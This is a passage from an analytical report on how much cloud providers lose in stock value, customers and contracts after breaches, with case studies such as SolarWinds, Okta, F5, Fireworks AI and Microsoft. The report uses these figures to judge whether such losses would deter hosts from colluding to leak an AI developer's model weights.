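When a stock's abnormal returns go back to zero, it has stopped falling behind but hasn't made up its earlier loss. A stock that loses 2% on Monday and then moves with the market is still 2% behind where it would have been. In the study by Maréchal and colleagues, abnormal returns similarly stayed near zero after the first few days, with no rebound to make up for the fall.

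Tosun compared 58 companies that announced their first breach between 2004 and 2019 with 111 similar companies in the same industries. On the day after the announcement, the breached companies' returns were 0.88 percentage points lower. Tosun found no evidence of an effect on their market value after one, three or five years, and concluded that investors had changed their minds.

The long-run result is weak evidence of a recovery because stock prices vary a lot over a year. If a stock's daily return typically differs by 2% from what we would expect given the market's movement, then over 250 trading days the gap would typically be 2% × √250, or about 32%. Averaging over 58 companies reduces this to about 4%, which is still enough to hide a permanent loss of 1% or 2%. The comparison with similar companies could hide some of the loss too, since Kamiya and colleagues found that competitors' stocks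 also fell by an average of 0.37% around an attack.

Clare and Coggeshall (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Discerning Cyber Risk*, written for the financial data and advisory group ISS. They followed US companies after 176 incidents from 2022 to 2024, each affecting at least 10,000 people. One trading day after an incident was reported, these companies' stocks had not fallen behind the average stock. They were 0.8% behind after 51 trading days, 2.6% after 101, 1.6% after 151 and 4.9% after 251, about a year.

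ISS has a commercial interest in finding large losses, because it sells a cyber risk score that the study recommends. Clare and Coggeshall's method is also simpler than an event study, since they subtract the average stock's return without estimating how each company's stock normally moves with the market. They report no test of significance.

Over a year, bad earnings, unrelated lawsuits or a change of management can also affect a company's stock price. Industry trends don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the gap after 251 days was even larger when Clare and Coggeshall compared banks with other banks and health companies with other health companies. But badly run companies may be both easier to hack and more likely to do poorly afterward. A gap that is absent on the first day and grows for a year fits this explanation, although it would also fit companies slowly losing customers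 after a breach.

By the same rough calculation as before, chance would typically move the average of 176 companies by about 2.4% over a year. A gap of 4.9% is about twice that, so it is borderline. Chance has a somewhat larger effect here because the gap is based on fewer than 176 companies. The price data end in December 2024, and almost no incident from that year has a full year of prices after it. A 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, provides some independent support for the result. It found that breached companies were 3.5% behind after a year.

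The insurance broker Aon gives much larger figures. Canadian Underwriter's *Cyberattacks lead to lower shareholder value* (2025) reports Aon's estimate that attacks that damaged a company's reputation reduced its value by an average of 27%. Aon's figure for major incidents in 2023 was 9%. The 27% covers only attacks that harmed the company's reputation, so it doesn't measure the average loss from a breach. But a host exposed for selling a customer's secrets would have a reputational crisis, so its case may resemble these attacks more than the average breach. Aon sells protection against these losses, so it has a commercial interest in high estimates.

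The table below sets out the main averages. The last column applies each percentage to a company worth $1.8 trillion.

| Study | Incidents | Time after the news | Average loss | Loss for a $1.8 trillion company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 776 news reports | 3-day window | 0.30% | $5 billion |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 thefts of personal data | 3-day window | 0.84% | $15 billion |
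| Tosun | 58 first breaches | The next day, against similar companies | 0.88% | $16 billion |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 167 incidents of all kinds | 3-day window | 0.89% | $16 billion |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Data breaches only | 3-day window | 1.3% | $23 billion |
| *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* | 54 material incidents | 7-day window | 3.07% | $55 billion |
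| Clare and Coggeshall | 176 large incidents | About a year | 4.86% | $87 billion |

The 3.07% figure is higher than the other short-term figures partly because companies reported an incident under this rule only if they judged it important to investors. The sample therefore leaves out the many minor attacks that newspapers cover. A leak of a frontier model would presumably count as important, so the 3.07% figure may be more relevant to a cloud provider than an average over all cyberattack news.

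### What the studies leave out

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an event study measures what investors expect a breach to cost. Those expectations may be wrong. If traders hear about a breach a week early, much of the fall in share price happens before the period the study measures, so the estimate is too small. The same work warns that disclosure laws have changed which breaches companies announce and how quickly, so results from 2005 and 2024 are not directly comparable. The data also omit breaches that companies keep hidden.

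Companies without publicly traded stock are missing as well, so these studies give no direct estimate of what a small private host would lose.

Insurance may also make the measured losses smaller than the full cost of a breach. In *Stock-Term market impact of major cyber-attacks*, Martins and Moutinho (2025) found that the stocks of the ten insurers most exposed to cyber risk fell by an average of 0.59% over three days around 53 major attacks. Martins and Moutinho see this as evidence that insurers absorb part of the cost. An insurer would probably refuse to pay for a leak that the host had arranged, so the host's shareholders would bear more of the loss.

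Results for individual companies also vary widely around the averages. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample, CARs ranged from −28% to +33%. Other news probably caused some of these extremes, since a cyberattack is unlikely to raise a company's value by a third. But large losses do sometimes follow breaches. Kamiya and colleagues note that Equifax's stock was almost a quarter lower two months after the company announced its 2017 breach. A host that sold a customer's weights might suffer a similar loss if its other customers concluded that it would sell their data too, although a hyperscaler's other businesses would reduce the loss.

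## Stock-price evidence on cloud and other service providers

Most companies in these studies lost data about their own customers or employees. A host that leaked weights would instead have failed a business that paid it to keep them safe, so companies that run software or store data for others are a closer comparison. Some specialized providers have lost a tenth or more of their value within days of a breach. Large providers' stocks show no clear fall, but a hyperscaler's stock moves so much on ordinary days that a loss of tens of billions of dollars could go unnoticed.

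### Breaches that come through a supplier

Benaroch (2021), in *Third-party induced cyber incidents*, examined 1,397 cyber incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Of these, 246 (about 18%) came through another company, such as a provider of computing services.

Clients lost about as much in these incidents as in breaches of their own systems, so investors do not seem to have excused clients when a supplier was at fault. If the same holds for AI, much of the damage from a leak would fall on the developer's shareholders, whose losses would not deter the cloud provider.

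The clients' loss may be even larger when the supplier is visible to the public. *Shareholder value implications of service failures in triads* examined 146 breaches of customer information and found that clients' shareholders lost more when the failure came from a "front-end" provider, one that deals directly with the client's customers, than when the client itself had failed. A cloud host is mostly invisible to its clients' customers, so Benaroch's result is probably the better guide.

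The results for the providers themselves matter more for deterrence. In Benaroch's study, small providers' stock prices fell significantly more, while large providers' stock prices showed no discernible drop.

Diversification could explain this. Suppose a breach drives away a fifth of the customers of one service. The provider loses about 20% of its value if that service earns all of its profit, but only 1% if the service earns 5% of its profit.

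Large providers' customers may also find it harder to leave. A business that has built its systems around one cloud would have to move its data and rewrite software, so it may stay with a provider it no longer trusts. This would do less to keep a developer whose weights the host leaked, because a developer that splits its weights already works with several hosts. The host's other customers would still have to do all of that work to leave.

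Both explanations imply that large providers really do lose little. But they may lose a good deal without researchers being able to see it.

### How large a loss could go unseen

If a company is worth $3 trillion and its abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day, the typical variation over three days is 1.5% × √3, or 2.6%, which is $78 billion. The loss from a single breach would have to be about twice that, or roughly $150 billion, to stand out statistically. A $50 billion loss would be within the normal variation for three days.

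Averaging several incidents reduces the noise. The table shows the smallest average loss that would be statistically significant if the incidents were independent and every stock varied this much.

| Incidents averaged | Smallest significant loss | For a $3 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | $153 billion |
| 10 | 1.6% | $48 billion |
| 25 | 1.0% | $31 billion |
| 100 | 0.5% | $15 billion |

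Even these figures understate the loss a study could reliably detect. If the true loss were exactly the size in the table, chance would push the measured average below the threshold for statistical significance about half the time, and the researcher would report no effect. There are also only a few hyperscalers, so researchers can't collect hundreds of serious breaches at them.

A null result for large providers therefore doesn't show that their losses were small, but it is evidence against very large losses. Shamis and colleagues assumed a 7.5% fall in stock price, which is almost three times the typical three-day variation and would usually be detectable after a single breach. If ordinary breaches caused falls that large at large providers, Benaroch should have detected them.

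Another study of large companies has the same weakness. *Impact of Cyberattacks on Stock Performance* (Tweneboah-Koduah, Atsu and Buchanan, 2018) covers 96 large US companies in the S&P 500 that suffered attacks between 2013 and 2017. Financial companies' stocks reacted clearly over three days, but those of information technology companies showed no significant reaction over short or long periods. The paper suggests that information technology companies may have better tools for handling attacks.

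That is possible, but the group was small. If a quarter of the 96 companies were in technology, the table implies that an average loss of just under 1% would have been too small to detect. For all 96 together, the only significant result covered the 61 days from a month before the announcement to a month after it, a period long enough that other news could have affected the stock prices.

### Whether rivals gain or lose

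*MORSE* argues that hosts will not collude, partly because a competitor with proof of a leak could take the guilty provider's customers. Stock prices can partly test this, since a breach at one provider should raise the value of its competitors if investors expect customers to switch.

By contrast, Parameswaran, Venkatesan and Gupta (2013) found in *Cloud Computing Security Announcements* that news of a cloud security breach lowered the stock prices of both the provider and its competitors. The falls were statistically significant, but not necessarily large.

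This result is compatible with Benaroch's. Cloud computing was young in 2013, and many companies still doubted whether they should hand over their data at all, so investors learned something about the whole industry from a breach. By 2020, they learned mostly about the provider that was breached. The average change in share price across providers of all sizes can also be statistically significant when only the small providers' shares fell.

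The stock prices of both the provider and its competitors also fell after announcements of new security measures. Investors may have seen the measures as a cost, or as a sign that the risk was worse than they had thought. But because prices fell after good news as well as bad, the falls may reflect something else, such as a poor period for cloud stocks.

*Information security breaches and IT security investments*, which covers 118 breaches from 2010 to 2017, reports that competitors' stocks rose when a company suffered a breach. That supports *MORSE*, but the sample was not limited to cloud providers. Kamiya and colleagues found the opposite, so it is unclear whether a breach raises or lowers competitors' stock prices.

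Whether a scandal helps or hurts a provider's rivals affects whether an honest host would report a plot. If rivals gain, a host that learns of collusion among the others profits by exposing it. If the scandal makes customers distrust every cloud, the honest host lowers its own value by speaking up and might prefer to say nothing.

How much business a host loses after a leak also depends on whether its customers have alternatives. Customers of a small host that leaked a model could choose among many others. But if Amazon, Microsoft and Google leaked one together, a customer that needed a cloud of that size would have few alternatives, and each of the three might keep business that it would have lost had it been caught alone. The models of collusion omit this effect because they treat a host's sanction as fixed. However, courts and governments might respond more harshly to a conspiracy among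 all three.

### SolarWinds, a specialist

SolarWinds sells software that companies use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into its Orion product, which gave them a way into customers' systems. According to HSToday, Orion brought in about 45% of SolarWinds' revenue, and more than 18,000 customers received the altered version.

The company disclosed the attack on December 14, 2020. Its stock fell 17% that day to $19.62, according to Glancy Law, a law firm that represents shareholders. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, said in a press release that the stock fell about 25% over two days and 35% by the end of the month. The S&P 500 rose about 1% over the same two days, so the market-adjusted loss was about 26%, which is far outside ordinary variation for a company of this size.

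SolarWinds had roughly 320 million shares, so the two-day fall reduced its market value by about $1.9 billion. The company spent about $3.5 million on the breach in the last quarter of 2020, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and $18 million to $19 million in the next, before insurance. These clean-up costs add up to just over 1% of the loss in market value, although investors were probably also expecting lawsuits and fines.

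SolarWinds stock was still about 25% below its pre-disclosure price, at $17.71, when the company reported its results for the first quarter of 2021, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 15%. MarketBeat (2021) reported in October 2021 that the stock was down 35% for the year. That figure overstates the damage because SolarWinds had by then separated its N-able business, a move it described in its first-quarter results, and shareholders held part of the old company's value as N-able stock.

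Most SolarWinds customers stayed after the attack. Before it, more than 90% renewed their maintenance contracts. The company expected the rate to drop to the low or mid 80s in 2021, but CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* gives 87% for the first quarter. The largest customer, a federal one, renewed and bought more. Only one customer, the email security company Mimecast, had publicly announced it was leaving. A year after the attack, the chief executive told Fortune (2021) that renewals were "almost back" to their earlier level, though quarterly revenue was 1.9% lower than a year before.

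New business fell more, with license revenue down 32.7% in the first quarter of 2021, from $37 million to $24.9 million. A first-time buyer can easily pick another monitoring system, while an existing customer has to replace software that is already running, as Mimecast did when it switched to a Cisco system. Part of the fall may have come from buyers choosing subscriptions instead, since subscription revenue grew by 16.4%.

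The SEC added no financial penalty to the almost $2 billion in market value that SolarWinds lost in two days. In October 2023 it charged the company and its head of security with misleading investors about the company's defenses. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC dropped the case for good that November, nearly five years after the stock fell. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes this as a matter of discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

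The SEC's complaint cites a 2018 presentation in which a SolarWinds engineer warned that a weakness in remote access could lead to "major reputation and financial loss". If that allegation is accurate, the company knew about the risk to its reputation and still didn't do enough about it. The allegation never went to trial, and neglecting a weakness differs from planning a theft. Still, the allegation is some reason to doubt that companies always act on reputational risks they have recognized.

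SolarWinds' loss is hard to apply to a hyperscaler because SolarWinds was more specialized. It earned 45% of its revenue from the affected product, so its 25% fall is like losing a little over half of that product's value. Suppose AI hosting makes up 5% of a $3 trillion hyperscaler and loses the same proportion of its value. The company would lose 2.8% of its value, or about $83 billion. If customers came to distrust its whole cloud business, and that business made up 40% of the company, the loss would be 22%, or about $670 billion. The 5% and 40% are invented, but the range shows how much the loss depends on whether the host's other customers think they could be next.

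### Okta and Snowflake

Okta runs login systems for other companies, so its business depends heavily on their trust. On October 20, 2023, it disclosed that a hacker had used stolen credentials to enter its customer support system and view files that customers had uploaded. Its stock fell by more than 11% that day. The S&P 500 fell by about 1.3%, so Okta's market-adjusted loss was roughly 10%.

Unlike SolarWinds, Okta recovered within months. Its revenue in the quarter ending in January 2024 was 19% higher than a year earlier, and by the end of February strong results had lifted the stock above its price before the disclosure. Okta was as specialized as SolarWinds, and customers could have switched to Microsoft's competing login service. But replacing a login system affects every employee and every application, so few customers would do it over one incident. The hacker had also reached the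 files of only a small fraction of Okta's customers.

Snowflake stores and analyzes other companies' data, which makes it the most similar of the three to a cloud host. In 2024 hackers logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Mandiant, Google's security business, and Snowflake notified about 165 organizations that their data might be at risk. An event study needs a single date on which investors learned the news, but Ticketmaster's owner, AT&T and others disclosed the data thefts at different times from late May to July. Snowflake had also published quarterly results shortly before the first reports, so investors were already revising their view of the company.

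Snowflake's customers did not leave in large numbers, and its product revenue in the quarter ending in July 2024 was about 30% higher than a year earlier. Databricks and the largest cloud providers sell similar services, but a customer would have to move its data and rewrite its queries to switch. Snowflake could also point out that the hackers had used customers' own passwords on accounts without multi-factor authentication, whereas a host that had sold a customer's weights could not blame the customer's security.

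### Provider breaches in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent stock-price reaction followed a breach at F5, whose BIG-IP products manage and protect network traffic for large companies and governments. Hackers took some of the BIG-IP source code, along with details of flaws F5 had not yet fixed. Source code resembles model weights in that a company's products depend on it and a thief can copy it without removing the original. But F5 owned the stolen code, whereas a cloud provider would be leaking a customer's property.

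F5 disclosed the theft on October 15, 2025, and its stock closed 3.6% lower, according to StockStory (2025). The stock fell roughly another 10% the next day, when Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) reported that people familiar with the matter blamed state-backed hackers from China. A study of only the announcement day would have missed most of the fall.

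On October 27, F5 forecast lower sales than analysts expected. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that demand would support mid-single-digit revenue growth in its next financial year, down from 10% in the last. It forecast growth of only 0% to 4%, however, because it expected some disruption to sales while customers dealt with the breach. The stock fell again in after-hours trading, by 5.8% in the version of the story that teiss carried and by 10% in one from Reuters. Executives said that they had not yet seen any effect on demand, so investors were reacting to sales they expected F5 to lose. F5 also called the previous year's growth exceptional, and its figures imply that growth would have slowed somewhat even without the breach.

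F5's customers had a direct reason to worry, because hackers could use the stolen information about security flaws to attack them. Stolen model weights would not endanger a cloud provider's other customers in this way, so those customers would have to infer from the provider's conduct that their own data was at risk.

A more modest case involved the kind of separation between customers that cloud hosts promise. In September 2026 Cloudflare disclosed a flaw that could have let one customer recover leftover data from another that had used the same machine. It had fixed the flaw and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. StockStory's *Cloudflare (NET) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026) reports that the stock fell 3.2%, a loss that later narrowed to 2.6%. Other security stocks were also falling, and Cloudflare's had risen by about 29% in a month, so we can infer almost nothing about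 the flaw's effect from a move of this size.

Salesforce's much larger fall is no easier to interpret. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, reports that the company's stock dropped 9.45% in one day in November 2026. Investors were reading about a cyberattack that involved data in some customers' Salesforce systems, about layoffs, and about the threat that AI poses to software companies. An event study would normally exclude a day with so much other news. Hackers also broke into Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, but the company is unlisted and so has no stock price to study.

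## Company accounts, lost customers and contracts at risk

A hyperscaler's stock moves too much for researchers to detect most losses from a breach. Its accounts are steadier, and they record what the company spent, borrowed and earned rather than what investors expect. They also include later costs, such as replacing servers six months after a breach, which a three-day event study misses unless investors expected them at the time.

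Company accounts and customer records suggest that after a breach, most customers stay and profits hold up. A cloud provider that hosts AI weights may have more to lose, because one developer can account for hundreds of billions of dollars of its future revenue, and some providers own part of the developer.

### Spending, debt and profit after an attack

*How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) tracks US public companies through 338 cyberattacks. It pairs each company with one that had not suffered the attack but was in the same industry and had similar size and profitability. The initial sample had 484 incidents, but 116 were excluded for missing financial filings and 30 for lack of a suitable match.

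They tracked both companies from four quarters before the attack became public to four quarters after. Suppose the attacked company's overhead rises from $100 million to $110 million a quarter, while the matched company's rises from $100 million to $104 million. The estimated effect of the attack is the difference, 6%. This method removes changes that affect the whole industry, such as inflation, but it works only if the two companies would have grown at the same rate without the attack.

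Across all 338 attacks, overhead (which includes office salaries, legal fees and marketing) was 7.1% higher two quarters after the attack than just before it. For a company that spends $500 million a quarter on overhead, that is about $35 million. The estimates for the quarter of the attack and the next four add up to about $137 million. Liabilities (everything a company owes) were 6.9% higher after two quarters. Profits from continuing business were clearly lower only in the third quarter.

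These averages combine 178 data breaches and 139 ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's computers and demand payment. The two groups followed very different patterns. The table gives the approximate changes three quarters after the attack.

| | Data breaches | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities | +13% | No clear change |
| Total assets | +7% | No clear change |
| Buildings and equipment | +8% | No clear change |
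| Research and development | +13% | No clear change |
| Money owed by customers | +19% | −11% |
| Operating income | No clear change | Lower |

Operating income can be negative, so Mutallimov and colleagues couldn't use ordinary logarithms to measure percentage changes. They used a similar function that also works for losses, and the average fall after ransomware was 5.1 on that scale. If the function takes profits in dollars, a swing from a $40 million profit to a $40 million loss is a fall of about 36. If one company in seven had such a swing and the rest saw no change, the average fall would be about 5.1.

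A leak of model weights would be more like a data breach than a ransomware attack, because the hosts' computers would keep running. Breached companies' operating income did not fall persistently, which weakens the case for relying on deterrence. These companies did borrow and invest more, but the extra borrowing isn't a loss in itself. A company that borrows $258 million to buy equipment also gains $258 million of equipment.

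It is also doubtful that the breaches caused all of this growth. Inventories were about 14% higher three quarters after a breach, and repairing computers doesn't require more stock. Hackers may have picked companies that were already expanding. In the year before the breach, these companies' assets seem to have grown by about 15% more than those of the matched companies. That estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out faster growth before the breach. The result for liabilities is more convincing, because they were level with the matched companies' for the two quarters before the breach became public and about 6% higher in the quarter when it did.

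The averages may also leave out the worst cases. After an attack, the share of companies with balance-sheet data fell about five percentage points more among the attacked companies than among their matches. Some of the missing companies may only have filed late, but any that failed or were sold would have dropped out of the averages.

### Lost sales and customers

Kamiya and colleagues also found that annual sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points after hackers took customers' personal data, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018). The fall was 3.4 points at large companies and 5.4 points at retailers, whose customers can easily shop elsewhere. Attacked companies' credit ratings stayed lower for three years. These companies were also more likely than others to raise money by borrowing, which fits the rise in liabilities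 that Mutallimov and colleagues found.

Suppose a cloud business with $100 billion in annual revenue expects to grow by 20% but grows by only 16.6%, so it loses $3.4 billion in sales. At a 35% profit margin, that is about $1.2 billion in lost profit a year. If the loss is permanent and investors value it at 20 times its annual amount, the company's value falls by $24 billion. For a $3 trillion company this is 0.8%, about the same as the average loss in the event studies. The margin and the multiple are invented, so the match is only rough, but it suggests that a 1% fall in a hyperscaler's stock would be a reasonable response to the sales that breached companies typically lose.

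The summary also describes the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, whose earnings before interest and taxes fell from $5.52 billion to $3.94 billion. Direct costs, including legal settlements, came to $292 million, so most of the fall had other causes. Lost shoppers were probably one of them. But Target was also losing heavily on its first Canadian stores, which it opened in 2013, so the breach probably explains only part of the fall.

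Evidence on whether customers leave after a data breach is more limited than it first appears. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) studied 287 data breaches and about 2,700 other scandals, such as pollution, labor abuses and legal violations. It found that customer churn, the share of existing customers who stop buying, rose after the other scandals, but it did not measure churn after breaches. For breaches, it used consumer surveys to measure brand strength, which fell by about 5.6% over two years.

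Quarterly customer churn was about 1.2 percentage points higher after a scandal, based on card and bank records. If all those customers left for good, a company would lose an extra 18% of its customers over four years. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the measure counts shoppers who skip one quarter as lost, even if they later return.

Many of the scandals involved deliberate conduct, so they are a closer match than an ordinary hack to a host selling a customer's weights. The customers are less comparable, because shoppers can switch far more easily than cloud customers can.

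Companies also pay to win back trust. Akey and colleagues found that companies gave about $0.7 million to $1.5 million more to charity each year after a breach. Companies that mainly sell to other businesses, as cloud providers do, didn't give measurably more. These sums are too small to affect a hyperscaler's decision whether to collude.

### Why the average loss is so much larger than the typical one

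Insurers and researchers also keep databases of what individual incidents cost. In *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky used records of about 12,000 incidents and found that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. For data breaches, the median loss was $170,000, but the mean was $5.87 million.

The mean is about 35 times the median because a few enormous losses raise it. If nine companies lose $200,000 each and one loses $100 million, the median loss is $200,000, while the mean is about $10 million.

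A breach costs more when it spreads to other companies. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) covers more than 1,500 such incidents between 2008 and 2024. The median loss for the company where the breach started was $4.7 million, ten times the median for incidents confined to one company. One loss in twenty was above $371 million.

We can estimate the mean from these two figures if the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, which is a common assumption for costs of this kind. The spread of the logarithms is then

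σ = ln(371 ÷ 4.7) ÷ 1.645 = 2.66,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the average that leaves one case in twenty beyond it. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), or about 34, which gives $160 million. Romanosky's data breaches had almost the same ratio.

A host deciding whether to leak should go by the mean loss, because it risks the rare disasters too. It should also expect a leak of frontier weights to cost much more than a typical incident. Yet even $371 million is small for a hyperscaler, and would not deter a host that stood to gain billions. These databases mostly record costs that become public, such as settlements, fines and repairs, so they leave out much of the business a company loses.

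Cyentia Institute also found that the other companies affected by such incidents now each lose about as much as the company where the breach began. This adds to the stock-price evidence that the developer would bear much of the harm from a leak.

### Fireworks AI

The breaches at Fireworks AI show how customers treat a host that fails to protect AI data. Fireworks runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company reported that the intruder had reached passwords and access keys that customers had stored with it (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or data.

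That changed on November 9, when Fireworks told customers that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Fireworks found no effect on its main service for running models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Most of the models it runs are already public, so the stolen weights may have been versions that customers were still adapting.

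A second breach occurred on October 24. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that hackers attacked a cloud provider hosting research machines for Fireworks, itself a host, and used it to get into those machines. A person familiar with the matter put the number of files involved in the tens of thousands, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

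Two customers cut their connections quickly. Uber had kept drivers' license data in storage that Fireworks could open. According to Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, which David cites, the company learned of the breach and severed its data connections with the vendor on October 9. Investigators did not establish until October 13 that the intruder had reached Uber's data (Deccan Chronicle, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach*, 2026). The breach affected more than 149,000 Uber users (Lilly, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, 2026).

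The document and workspace company Notion also acted before it knew the full damage. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks first notified the company on the evening of November 2, about a dataset that turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after. It did not learn until November 6 that hackers might have taken its customers' data, and later found that the stolen files included transcripts of conversations with its AI. It no longer runs openly available models through Fireworks.

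Uber and Notion both acted on suspicion, which suggests that a host could lose business before anyone proved its part in a leak. But they are two customers out of more than 10,000, and cutting a data connection doesn't necessarily end a contract. Leaving was also easy, at least for Notion, because many other hosts can run the same public models.

Investors don't seem to have expected many more customers to leave. They valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July 2026. In November, after the two breaches had exposed customers' data and unfinished models, the company was discussing new funding at about twice that valuation, $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Claims Journal. The talks might still fail, and the valuation might have been higher without the breaches.

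### Microsoft after the 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email at 22 organizations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the login tokens that give users access to their mailboxes.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, published its review in April 2024. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and waited until March 2024 to correct it, even though it had found no evidence for a central part of that explanation.

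The government kept buying from Microsoft. In May 2024, Senators Eric Schmitt and Ron Wyden objected to a Defense Department plan to move to a more expensive set of Microsoft licenses. In September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a government-wide agreement with Microsoft that it expected would save $3.1 billion in the first year. The agency struck similar deals with Google and Amazon around the same time, so the discounts are weak evidence that Microsoft had lost the government's trust.

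Microsoft may have lost some federal contracts, but this can't be checked because it doesn't publish its sales to the federal government. Its total cloud revenue still grew by 23%, to $168.9 billion, in the year to June 2025.

The largest visible cost was security work. In September 2024, Microsoft said this work involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $10 billion a year. But many of them had probably worked on security before, and other attacks had also given Microsoft reason to spend more.

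Federal agencies stayed with Microsoft partly because their email, documents and login systems run on its software, and replacing all of these at once would be slow and expensive. If a host deliberately sold a customer's secrets, agencies would have a much stronger reason to leave, but moving would be no easier.

### The forecasts of 2013

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from Microsoft, Google and other American internet companies. Many people expected foreign customers to abandon American clouds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research group in Washington, forecast that American providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. An analyst at the research company Forrester thought the wider industry could lose up to $180 billion by 2016.

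The foundation based its range on American providers losing 10% or 20% of the foreign market to competitors. It cited a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States had canceled a project with an American provider and 56% were less likely to use one.

Some customers did leave, including the German government, which announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with the American telecommunications company Verizon. But Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Microsoft was named in the leaked documents, and annualized revenue from its business cloud services still grew from $4.4 billion in mid-2014 to $12.1 billion two years later.

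The forecasts could still be right despite this growth, because they estimated sales that the companies would otherwise have made. In 2015 the foundation argued that the losses would probably exceed its original estimate of $35 billion. Still, many customers who said in a survey that they were less likely to buy evidently kept buying. European companies had few local clouds of comparable size, and many customers may have blamed the US government more than the providers, an excuse that a host leaking weights for money would not have.

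### What an AI developer's contract is worth to a host

All of these companies had thousands of customers, and no single customer mattered much. AI hosting is concentrated in fewer customers. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in signed business it had not yet delivered, and about 45% of it, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Google's cloud business reported a backlog of $240 billion at that time, and Amazon's reported $244 billion.

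Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic left, its hosts would probably lose far less than this, because only part of that revenue would be profit.

Suppose a host has a ten-year contract worth $100 billion. In this example, whose costs are invented, it receives $10 billion a year, spends $6 billion on buildings and chips and $1.5 billion on electricity and staff, and keeps $2.5 billion. If the host values a dollar next year at about 8% less than a dollar today, ten years of this profit is worth about $17 billion today, a sixth of the contract's total.

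The 25% margin is a guess. Amazon's cloud business as a whole had an operating margin of 37% in 2024, which would raise the lost profit to about $25 billion. But The Information reported in 2025 that Oracle kept only about 14% of its revenue from renting out servers with Nvidia chips, before subtracting some other costs. At that margin, the lost profit would be about $9 billion.

A host can also rent the same machines to someone else. If it has already paid for the buildings and chips, each year they stand idle costs it $8.5 billion, which is the lost revenue minus the electricity and staff it no longer needs. If it finds a new customer at the same price after six months, it loses about $4 billion in total. If the new customer pays 20% less, it loses about another $12 billion.

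Finding that customer should be easy while computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune, which suggests that developers were paying high prices for whatever capacity they could get. A host with a quarter of Anthropic's commitments, on the terms above, would lose about $38 billion in profit if it lost them before paying for the buildings and chips. If it had already paid, it would lose about $10 billion if it could rent out the machines again within six months, but about $128 billion if they stood idle for all ten years.

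Scarcity would also make it harder for the developer to leave. Anthropic adapts its software to run on Amazon's and Google's own chips, and a new host would need enough free machines and time to set them up. If the weights are secret-shared among five hosts so that any three can rebuild them, and three collude, the two honest hosts left are too few to run the service. The developer would have to find another host, lower the threshold or keep paying one of the colluding hosts for a while. In a glut of computing capacity, by contrast, the developer could leave at once and the host's machines might stand idle for years.

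Any fall in the host's stock price would already include this lost profit, but calculating the profit separately gives a second estimate for hyperscalers, which is useful since we can learn little from their stock prices.

### Losses that don't depend on being caught

Cloud providers that own part of a developer have another reason not to leak its weights. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake then worth about $135 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court filings.

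If a leak reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on its 2025 stake, even if nobody ever traced the leak to it. This loss therefore belongs outside the detection probability. If D is what a host loses through the harm to the developer, the host colludes only if

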